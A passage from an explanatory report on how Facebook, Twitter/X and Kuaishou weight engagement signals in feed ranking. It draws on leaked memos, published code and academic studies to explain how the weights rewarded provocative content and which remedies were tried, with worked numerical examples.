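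The scale fits the survey rather poorly, because people said that who they interacted with mattered more than how. The points for different types of interaction vary by a factor of 30, while the multipliers for relationships vary by a factor of only about three if friends counted at 1. On that assumption, a long comment from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from a friend. The survey also asked about feedback but apparently not about the posts themselves or what the comments said, a criticism that Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society made to Metz.

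The points defined a metric for judging success, and Facebook ranked the feed to raise that metric. Facebook doesn't publish its ranking weights, but suppose they matched the points, with 1 for a like, 5 for an angry reaction and 30 for a significant comment. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's vacation photo and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. If the same user has a 3% chance of liking a political post, a 2% chance of an angry reaction and a 2% chance of a significant comment, that post scores 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.73. The political post ranks higher even though the user is less than a third as likely to like it.

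The formula also included "downstream MSI," a prediction of the comments and shares that a post would get as people passed it along. Suppose the user has a 1% chance of resharing the political post, and the reshare would draw five significant comments. If each comment counts for its full 30 points, this adds 0.01 × 5 × 30 = 1.5 points, twice the points the post got from the user's own likely reactions.

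### Why the errors added up

In the linear model of the first section, a bias cancels only if its loadings have different signs or some of the weights are negative. Comments, reshares and angry reactions all seem to have positive loadings on provocation, so no set of positive weights on these signals could have removed the bias. Likes probably had a smaller loading, and the new formula made them count for less.

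In 2018, the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments were significant and the shares had no added text, the comments were worth 480,000 points and the shares 65,000, for a total of 545,000 before any discount for interactions between strangers. The formula gave an argument as many points as a friendly conversation of the same length. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the formula was rewarding divisive posts while self-care articles and animal stories did poorly. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the matter, but Facebook's data scientists cited the complaint in a memo that reached a similar conclusion.

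Other evidence suggests that these signals rise together. A Facebook memo from November 2018 reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in which articles with more emoji reactions also had more reshares. The relation was strongest for angry reactions, where an increase of two standard deviations went with 21% more reshares. This is only a correlation, and part of it reflects general popularity, since "love" reactions also went with more reshares.

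Publishers and politicians then changed what they posted. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and blamed the new formula. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own negativity, but the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The formula favored provocative posts, and it also seems to have increased the supply of them.

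### The angry reaction

Facebook had introduced five emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry," before it adopted MSI. From 2017 it counted each one as five likes, on the theory that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response. Zuckerberg even encouraged users to choose "angry" when they disliked something, although doing so made Facebook show more of it. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace how the weights changed:

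| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content. That year staff proposed giving different types of reaction different weights, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. Further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This undermined the original reason for the high weight, since MSI was supposed to reward feedback that people found meaningful to receive.

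Some commentators thought the press made too much of the angry reaction. Reason (2021) pointed out that "love" had the same weight and was far more common, with 11 billion uses a week compared with 429 million for "angry". At five points each, "love" reactions would have contributed 55 billion points a week and angry reactions about 2 billion. Likes would have contributed another 63 billion, so angry reactions would have made up less than 2% of the total for the three.

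This is a good reason to doubt that the angry reaction was the main problem. Comments, which were worth up to 30 points, and the predictions about reshares probably did more to promote provocative posts. But ranking depends on differences between posts, and a signal that is rare overall can matter a lot for the posts where it is concentrated. After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their level of activity did not change. Facebook made other changes around the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, so the cut may not account for all of the improvement.

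### Did the change work?

By Facebook's business measures, the formula mostly worked at first. In tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found content from close connections more meaningful and more trustworthy. But the results varied by country. In India, the formula reduced the number of daily users on Android phones. By the end of September, Facebook was using a mix of meaningful social interactions (MSI) and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased how often people opened Facebook.

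The effects on satisfaction and well-being were small or absent. In a 2018 holdout test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, which would be equivalent to a rise from 40% to about 40.2% of users. Another internal document describes the effects on users' satisfaction with the feed and on its relevance as not significant or barely significant. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

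Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. Ranking changes rarely have measurable effects on answers to such broad questions. But if the two groups were equal in size, the survey could usually detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average benefit to well-being was probably tiny. This is disappointing, since well-being was Zuckerberg's public reason for the change.

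The comparison could not capture the formula's full effect, because both groups saw posts from the same publishers and parties. If a Polish party made its posts more negative to suit the new formula, people in the holdout saw those posts too, though perhaps fewer of them. The difference between the groups therefore leaves out most of the harm that reached both.

Several leaked internal analyses found low quality among the most engaging posts about politics and health. A 2019 analysis found that items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to score as low quality on Facebook's own system. A 2020 analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, got fewer "good for the world" and more "bad for the world" survey answers than average. These analyses show that engagement and quality conflicted, but not how much of the conflict MSI caused.

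Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, used Italian and US surveys to look for effects of the 2018 formula on political views. In the Italian surveys, from June 2017 to June 2018, people who used the internet to form political opinions became about 5 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate center, relative to people who did not. The earlier average was 36%. In the US surveys, from 2016 to 2019, Facebook users became about 4 to 7 points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, relative to users of other social media, from an average of 19%.

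This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence that MSI made people more extreme. The Italian surveys did not ask about Facebook use, and Italy held an election in March 2018, though the result holds when the months before the election are excluded. Randomized experiments on some US users in 2020 also suggest otherwise. Giving users a chronological feed or removing reshares from their feeds for three months changed what they saw but had no significant effect on their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that the experiments were short and covered a small fraction of users, whereas MSI changed the feed for everyone at once.

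### Facebook's reply

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. The company gave a longer defense in a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, where it said MSI was based on research on well-being. It pointed out that polarization had fallen in some countries where many people used social media, and that polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps with no ranking. The company acknowledged that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but said it had tools to remove hateful content and limit the spread of problematic posts.

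The memo's arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization are reasonable. But they do little to rebut the narrower claim Facebook's own researchers had made, that the formula rewarded provocative and low-quality posts and encouraged publishers to make more of them.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing it. He said people will exploit any optimization in some ways, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce the damage.

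### Why the integrity team's tools were not enough

One of the team's tools was the demotion, which cut a post's score, often by half, if Facebook's systems judged the post to be bad. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even after being halved, a score of a billion was enough to put a post at the top of anyone's feed. Demotions therefore failed on the posts that the formula scored highest, and a cap on scores would have helped.

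In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI in the formula for political and health content, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false posts. The team then proposed extending the change to other content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition made the problem hard to fix. The feed maximized MSI, and Facebook also used MSI to help decide which changes to launch. If provocative posts inflate MSI, a change that removes them will tend to lower MSI even when it improves the feed. A launch test can detect an error in the ranking formula only if it uses a measure that doesn't share the error.

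### Repairs and their measured effects

In 2021 Facebook went further for political posts, which it calls civic content, and stopped ranking them higher when it predicted that someone would comment on or share them. Its public announcement, in *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), described this more mildly as putting "less emphasis" on those predictions. Facebook has not published a figure for the effect of its change. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues described also modified their ranking of civic and health content.

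The model by Germano and colleagues gives a good theoretical reason to treat politics separately. In it, people with extreme views are more likely to like or share political items, so giving likes and shares more weight spreads extreme and inaccurate content. If people of all views are equally likely to react, as may be true of soft news, the same weight concentrates attention on items near the truth. How much likes and shares reflect provocation therefore depends on the topic, so a single set of weights for all posts will be wrong for some of them.

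Facebook's parent company, Meta, partly reversed this policy in January 2025. It said it would treat civic content from people and pages a user follows more like other content, using signals such as liking and viewing posts. It is unclear whether comments and shares regained their old weight. In *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (2025), Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, called the algorithm changes the least clear part of that month's announcements and probably the most consequential.

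Facebook also tried adding signals with different errors. In 2019 it began asking random users whether a post was worth their time. When it added predicted answers to the ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. The launch document, which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, calls the signal "Engagement-Based Worth Your Time." The name suggests that Facebook predicted the answers from engagement, which could bring back some of the provocation bias. If so, the predictions still kept enough of the survey's independent information to reduce views of misinformation.

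A second new signal came from the small X on each post, which lets a user dismiss it. People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. If one view in 20 leads to a positive reaction, only about one in 4,000 leads to a negative one. Facebook trained a model on this sparse feedback to predict how likely a user was to dislike any given post. An internal analysis from 2022 compared users whose ranking included this prediction with a control group:

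| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Survey: worth your time | +3.3% |
| Survey: helps to understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Survey: leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8 to −10% |

These results are encouraging because the surveys measured something other than the dismissals the model learned from. They also fit the linear model. Provocation presumably makes people more likely to dismiss a post, so subtracting predicted dislikes reduces the bias that comments and reshares add. But people can abuse the signal by dismissing or reporting posts to hurt their opponents. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of users helped identify low-quality accounts. An organized campaign would find that diversity harder to fake.

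The weight on angry reactions has also changed sign, and Meta now lists predicted angry reactions among the signals that reduce a post's distribution. Suppose that, apart from noise, comments equal v + b and angry reactions equal v + 3b, where v is value and b is provocation. Weights of 1.5 on comments and −0.5 on angry reactions then give v plus noise, because the b terms cancel (1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0). A negative weight can therefore make a signal useful even if a positive weight on it made the formula worse. Meta's list also includes the number of further comments a post is likely to get if the user comments on it or shares it, so something like downstream MSI seems to have survived.

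Facebook also considered who was engaging with a post. A 2020 study of how to rank comments found that content with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than content that appealed to a politically uniform one. Favoring such content reduced engagement with bullying comments and was associated with more helpful and respectful language. Suppose one comment gets 100 likes from supporters of one party and none from the other, while another comment gets 40 likes from each side. Ranking by total likes puts the partisan comment first, 100 to 80. Scoring each comment by the smaller of its two counts puts the other one first, 40 to 0.

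This works because an attack on one side usually pleases only the other. It should work better for likes than for replies, since people from both sides may reply to argue, as they may well have done under BuzzFeed's post. It does not correct errors that both sides share, such as a weakness for clickbait.

### The minimal integrity holdout

Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout," described in the first section, was a random group of users whose ranking formula had fewer quality terms, such as those against clickbait. These users were more active than others at first but less active in the long run, and the size of the later decline is not public.

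The effect changed sign between one month and two years, so even a six-month test could have led to the wrong conclusion. Iyer told Tech Policy Press that it is hard to persuade people to accept a change that hurts their metrics now but will help in two years. The obvious explanation for the reversal is that clickbait gets clicks immediately, while the disappointment it causes builds up slowly and affects whether people come back. The published results do not test this explanation directly.

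The holdout probably also understates the long-run value of the quality terms. Facebook still demoted clickbait for nearly everyone, which discouraged publishers from producing it, so people in the holdout saw less of it too. If Facebook had removed the terms for all users, publishers would have had a reason to produce more clickbait, and activity might have fallen further or sooner.

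## Twitter: choosing weights and testing engagement against stated preferences

Outsiders know more about Twitter's weights than about those of any other large platform, because Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published them. Researchers have also used Twitter to study how to choose weights and whether users want the tweets that an engagement formula picks for them.

### The weights Twitter published in 2023

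On March 31, 2023, Twitter released much of the code for its recommender. Its main ranking formula was a weighted sum of ten predictions, each the probability that a user would take a certain action on a tweet. Social Media Today and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* list most of the positive weights. Nine of the ten were:

| Predicted action | Weight |
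|---|---|
| User replies, and the tweet's author engages with the reply | 75 |
| User replies | 13.5 |
| User opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a tweet | 12 |
| User opens the conversation and likes or replies to a tweet | 11 |
| User opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 |
| User retweets | 1 |
| User likes | 0.5 |
| Negative feedback (asks for less, mutes or blocks) | −74 |
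| User reports the tweet | −369 |

The tenth weight, for watching an attached video, was close to zero. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an early analysis by CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, rather than 13.5. Twitter changed the file once after releasing it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* That change probably explains the difference.

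An invented tweet shows how much the rare actions matter:

| Predicted action | Probability | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | +0.05 |
| Retweet | 1% | +0.01 |
| Reply | 2% | +0.27 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 0.2% | +0.15 |
| Report | 0.1% | −0.369 |

The positive terms add up to 0.48, and more than half of that comes from the 2% predicted chance of a reply. A 0.1% predicted chance of a report then cuts the score to 0.11. Halving that chance to 0.05% would raise the score to 0.30, enough to beat another tweet scoring 0.20. The predicted chance of a like would have to rise by 37 percentage points to have the same effect.

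Ranking posts by predicted replies rewards provocation. Large negative weights can offset some of this effect, as predicted dislikes did at Facebook, but they also magnify any error in predicting reports, and a model has few reports to learn from.

### What X has disclosed since

X published new ranking code in January 2026 but removed the weights, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) noted. A May release also lacked them, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. X restored the signal weights in August 2026 in a codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch story excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

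The August formula combined about 60 predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action. It does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. People soon claimed, incorrectly, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 / 0.5). According to the blog post, rare actions need large weights to have any influence because their probabilities are so small.

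X now adjusts the sum to get the final score. It multiplies the sum by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and it lowers the scores of second and later posts by the same author. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, it maps the score to a narrow range just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a positive total.

The weights were still public in December 2026, and X changes them every few weeks. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, who follows each release with AI help, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while the like weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. The "not interested" penalty fell from about 86 times the like weight to 79 times, but it grew relative to the weight on a reply between people who follow each other, which stayed at 20.

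Publishing the weights doesn't show why X chose them or whether they are good. Their effect also depends on the predictions they multiply, and outsiders can't see the user data behind those predictions.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Three studies led by the computer scientist Smitha Milli examine how to choose weights. In the earliest, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, done partly inside Twitter, Milli and colleagues aimed to avoid choosing them by hand. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise. Nobody observes V, but it affects what the user does. They therefore seek to calculate the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did, and to use it in place of a weighted sum.

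For this they needed an anchor, an action whose relation to value they were willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. They also considered likes (then called "favorites") but pointed out that people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

Here is a simplified version of the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose half of all items are unvalued and users press the button on 1% of items overall. Since they never press it on valued items, they must press it on 2% of unvalued ones. Suppose also that they press it on only 0.2% of the items they reply to. If the 2% rate for unvalued items holds whether or not users reply, then 0.2% / 2% = 10% of the items they reply to are unvalued, so there is a 90% chance that a user values an item they reply to.

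The same calculation fails for clicks, because people often click on something to find out what it is and only then press "See less often." If people press the button after 2.5% of clicks, the calculation implies that 2.5 / 2 = 125% of clicked items are unvalued, which is impossible. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the method to three days of Twitter notifications. Their simplest model gave negative probabilities of value for almost every action.

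They solved it by letting the use of the button depend on whether the user had clicked on or opened the notification. To estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value, they compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If people click on 4% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, then they click on 4% of the notifications they don't value and 16% of the ones they do, since the average of 4 and 16 is 10. One in five clicks on the chosen notifications is then on one the user doesn't value. If 1% of people who click also press the button, they make up 5% of those who clicked on something they didn't value, and the model can use that 5% as the new baseline for judging what people do after a click.

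The full model estimated a 65% chance that a user values a notification they clicked on, 77% if they watched a video, 84% if they followed a link and 93% if they replied. The estimate for retweets was higher still. A weighted sum gives a long session in the app the same weight in every case, but the model's estimates also depended on how behaviors were combined. A long session was strong evidence of value if the user had entered the app by opening the notification (91%), but weak evidence if they were already in the app and clicked on it there (64%).

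The method rests on three assumptions about the anchor besides the one that links it to value:

- Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button depends on whether they value the item.
- Pressing the button does not affect the other recorded actions, which is plausible if people press it last.
- Once someone has pressed the button, what they did beforehand says nothing more about value.

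The second and third assumptions seem reasonable for a strong complaint. The assumption that random notifications are worthless is harder to accept, and Milli and colleagues describe this step as a heuristic. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, people would click more on the chosen notifications for reasons unrelated to value, and the model would overestimate the value of clicks.

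A biased anchor is a more serious problem, because it biases every other estimate. Suppose people press the button on only 0.5% of the celebrity gossip they don't value, compared with 2% of other unvalued items, because gossip seems too trivial to complain about. If half the gossip that people reply to is unvalued, they press the button on 0.25% of it. The model divides 0.25 by 2 and estimates that 12.5% is unvalued, when the true figure is 50%. More data would narrow the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting it. The method replaces dozens of judgments about weights with one about the anchor, which is easier to examine but must be correct.

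Milli and colleagues mainly tested whether the results made sense, for example whether a like counted for more than a click. This is a fairly weak test because they had already revised the model after an earlier version failed it. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers but didn't do so in this study.

### Value, manipulation and noise

When a platform chooses how much weight to give each user action, it needs to consider how well the action tracks value, how accurately it can predict the action, and how easily content producers can fake it. *Choosing the Right Weights*, by Milli and colleagues, models all three. As the first section explained, the weight that is best for users is proportional to the action's value-faithfulness (how much more often people take it on the better of two items) divided by the variance of the prediction.

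This rule helps to explain Twitter's enormous weight on reports. It can give a rare action a large weight, but only if the model predicts that action well. Suppose the better of two tweets is 10 percentage points more likely to be liked, and the model's predictions of likes have a standard error of 5 points. Dividing 0.1 by 0.05² gives 40. Suppose the better tweet is also 0.1 points less likely to be reported, with a standard error of 0.1 points. Dividing 0.001 by 0.001² gives 1,000, so a report should count 25 times as much as a like, in the opposite direction. If the standard error for reports is 0.3 points instead, the result drops to about 111, and a report should count less than three times as much as a like.

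Their Facebook test, mentioned in the first section, used emoji reactions to links shared in 2017. They treated "love" as the sign of user value, and measured the value-faithfulness of each other reaction by its correlation with "love." They used each month's data to set the weights for ranking the next month's links. The rule gave the most weight to "love" and "wow," whereas a rule that ignored noise would have favored "love" and "like." The resulting ranking beat Facebook's own 2017 weights on both user value and misinformation.

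The gain in user value results partly from defining it by "love," which Facebook's weights were not designed to maximize. The drop in misinformation is better evidence, since that measure came from fact-checkers. Both results come from reranking old data, so they don't show how people would have reacted to the new feed.

Manipulation matters in a different way. In the two-producer model from the first section, a producer might end every post with a question to attract replies. The cost rises with the square of the effort, so a producer stops when the next bit of effort costs more than the better chance of ranking first is worth. The effort a producer chooses is then

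effort = f × weight / difficulty,

where f measures how much a slightly higher score improves the chance of ranking first.

The two producers' efforts cancel out, so the best weights for users don't depend on how hard each action is to fake. But the producers waste that effort, so the best weights for them favor actions that are hard to fake. They waste the most when noise in the ranking is at an intermediate level. If the ranking is almost random, effort is pointless, and if it is almost perfectly accurate, the better item wins anyway.

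The efforts no longer cancel if one producer finds the action easier to fake. Suppose a spam farm can attract replies four times as easily as a newsroom. By the formula above, the spam farm makes four times the effort, which raises its score relative to the newsroom's. If f stays the same, this advantage grows with the square of the weight, because a higher weight increases both the extra effort and the amount that effort adds to the score. In this version, users would also benefit from lower weights on actions that are easy to fake.

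X seems to have acted on a similar concern. According to Mick, it labels posts that push people to reply, and it describes the label as stopping predicted replies from counting when such a post is ranked. The public code is missing one switch, so it is unclear whether this rule is active. Ignoring predicted replies only for these posts would let X keep a high weight on replies to other posts.

### Did users want what the algorithm showed them?

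For the third study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. The paper is the journal version of their 2023 preprint of the same title. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

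The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, measured in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. The researchers asked some questions only about political tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
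| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The algorithm also made readers slightly more sad, anxious and happy. The researchers had expected less anger, sadness and anxiety because they reasoned that Twitter tests its algorithms for retention and that people come back to things that make them feel good.

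Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. Yet these users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Time spent and survey answers therefore disagreed about politics, so surveys could help a designer correct the time-spent signal.

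The algorithm's large penalties for reports and negative feedback apparently did not prevent this. Twitter published the penalty weights a month after the study, so they may have been somewhat different in February. If they were similar, the penalties were not enough to offset the effect of the positive weights.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). Readers' own judgments of anger or hostility may be unreliable, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results. Twitter's algorithm also affects the chronological feed used for comparison, because it influences which accounts people follow and may encourage those accounts to write angrier tweets. The study could therefore understate the algorithm's total effect. However, the worse feelings people had about the other side right after reading a tweet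 may not last, which would fit the lack of effect on attitudes in the 2020 feed experiments described in the previous section.

### Replies and the gap between behavior and values

A later study points to replies as a likely cause of the gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 US users of X in the fall of 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then correlated each user's ranking of the values with how common the values were in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

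The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the user followed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. It was −0.15 for the values that X's algorithm amplified among those posts. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The posts people liked or reposted fit their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to argue, and that X then shows them more posts to argue with, since its 2023 weights counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. The evidence on replies is thin because the data include only about 65 of them, or 6.8% of 961 actions by 149 people. The study also did not test whether replying caused the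 mismatch.

The anchor study had found that replies were strong evidence of value. The two results concern different products and years, and "value" means different things in them. A biased anchor could also explain the difference, since someone enjoying an argument has no reason to press "See less often."

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed part of the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts meant to make people angry), and that in July X had given predicted replies a "15x boost" for friends' posts. He said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude but gave no data. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that, in the public code, the change adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other,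 so the weight becomes 20, four times its usual value.

For example, if a user has a 4% chance of replying to a stranger's post and a 2% chance of replying to a friend's, the reply terms used to be 0.20 and 0.10. With the higher weight, the friend's post gets 0.40 and moves ahead. The change treats a reply to a friend as better evidence of value than a reply to a stranger, much as Facebook's closeness multipliers did.

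### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that used survey answers alone. Each participant had rated roughly 20 tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

Tweets in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less hostility toward political opponents than those chosen by Twitter's algorithm. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell mainly because the feed removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

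Survey answers therefore have their own error, because people say they want posts that agree with them, including hostile ones. A designer who cares only about what each user wants might not count this as an error, but one who added surveys to make political discussion less hostile would be disappointed. This preference may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. Also, Twitter had picked half the tweets in Milli and colleagues' small pool for engagement, so people may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

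They addressed this by using hostility to break ties. Suppose a participant wants 6 of the 20 tweets, is indifferent to 8 and rejects 6. The feed includes the 6 wanted tweets and fills its 4 remaining places from the 8 the participant is indifferent to, starting with those that aren't hostile toward political opponents. This greatly reduced the amplification of hostile tweets without increasing the share from the reader's own side, compared with both the algorithm and the chronological feed.

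The remedy doesn't lower the survey scores, because it only swaps tweets with equal scores. But it depends on having many ties, which are common here because the survey allows only three answers. A platform that predicts survey answers would have finer-grained scores, such as 0.412 and 0.409, that almost never tie. It would have to treat close scores as equal or put an explicit weight on hostility, and some users would then lose tweets they would rather have seen.

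Ranking by users' broader values could have a similar side effect. Epstein's team built a browser extension that reorders feeds this way, and Epstein warns in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that it could echo people's own tastes. The team also suggests promoting posts that express values shared across political divides.

Milli and colleagues would still use engagement, because it is useful evidence of what interests people. They acknowledge that platforms funded by advertising may resist changes that reduce time spent, but they cite one experiment in which moving posts that were highly hostile toward political opponents lower in Twitter feeds did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

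## Kuaishou: training a video feed to bring users back

In the cases so far, companies mostly used retention to judge ranking changes they had already made. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose two main feeds have about 400 million daily users, trained part of its recommender directly on retention. Retention is an appealing training signal because a misleading thumbnail can get a click today but gives users no reason to come back tomorrow. It is also hard to use, since a return visit comes hours or days later, depends on much besides the feed, and may result from dozens of videos.

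### What chronological feeds show about engagement

Ranking by predicted engagement already seems to raise retention. The best evidence comes from experiments that gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public figures:

| Experiment | Change under the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, documented in 2018 | Time spent −3% after 10 days, and still falling |
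| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent −20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent −10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, users kept on the old feed since 2016 | About 38% fewer impressions a day |

These figures measure use, not return visits, though retention also fell in the platforms' own long-term tests mentioned in the first section. The normal feeds were ranked using quality terms and many other signals in addition to engagement predictions. The experiments therefore show that a full ranking system beats a roughly chronological one, but they don't show that giving engagement more weight would raise retention further.

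Workshop participants thought that retention increased most with long, effortful or deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author. Facebook's 2018 formula followed similar logic, but within about a year it no longer increased how often people opened the app.

### Why the best weights are hard to find

A second workshop, with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, looked at how companies predict long-run effects from short tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. Few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn the weights from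 them.

Ordinary usage data is a poor substitute for an experiment, because people with more free time both click more and come back more. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-run effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Short tests usually get the direction right, though. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Participants thought reversals were rare, but one of the main exceptions they named was changes to content quality signals, which are among the main tools for correcting engagement.

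### An agent that sets the weights

In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) kept Kuaishou's engagement predictions and trained an agent by reinforcement learning to choose their weights. Each time the app requests videos, the agent outputs eight weights between 0 and 4, one each for the predictions of watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the creator's page. A video's score is the usual weighted sum of its predictions, and the user gets the six videos with the highest scores.

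The agent's main goal is to shorten the time between sessions. If T_1 is the gap between this session and the next, T_2 the gap after that, and so on, it tries to minimize

T_1 + γ × T_2 + γ² × T_3 + …,

where γ is 0.95, so later gaps count slightly less. A second network, called a critic, estimates this total from the user's current situation and the chosen weights. The agent can then learn from the critic's estimate at every request without knowing which video brought the user back.

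Because return visits give so little feedback, the researchers added immediate engagement as a helper reward. This reward is the number of seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so a like counts as much as one second of viewing. They also added a bonus for unfamiliar situations to encourage exploration. A separate critic estimates these helper rewards, which keeps them from dominating the estimate of return time.

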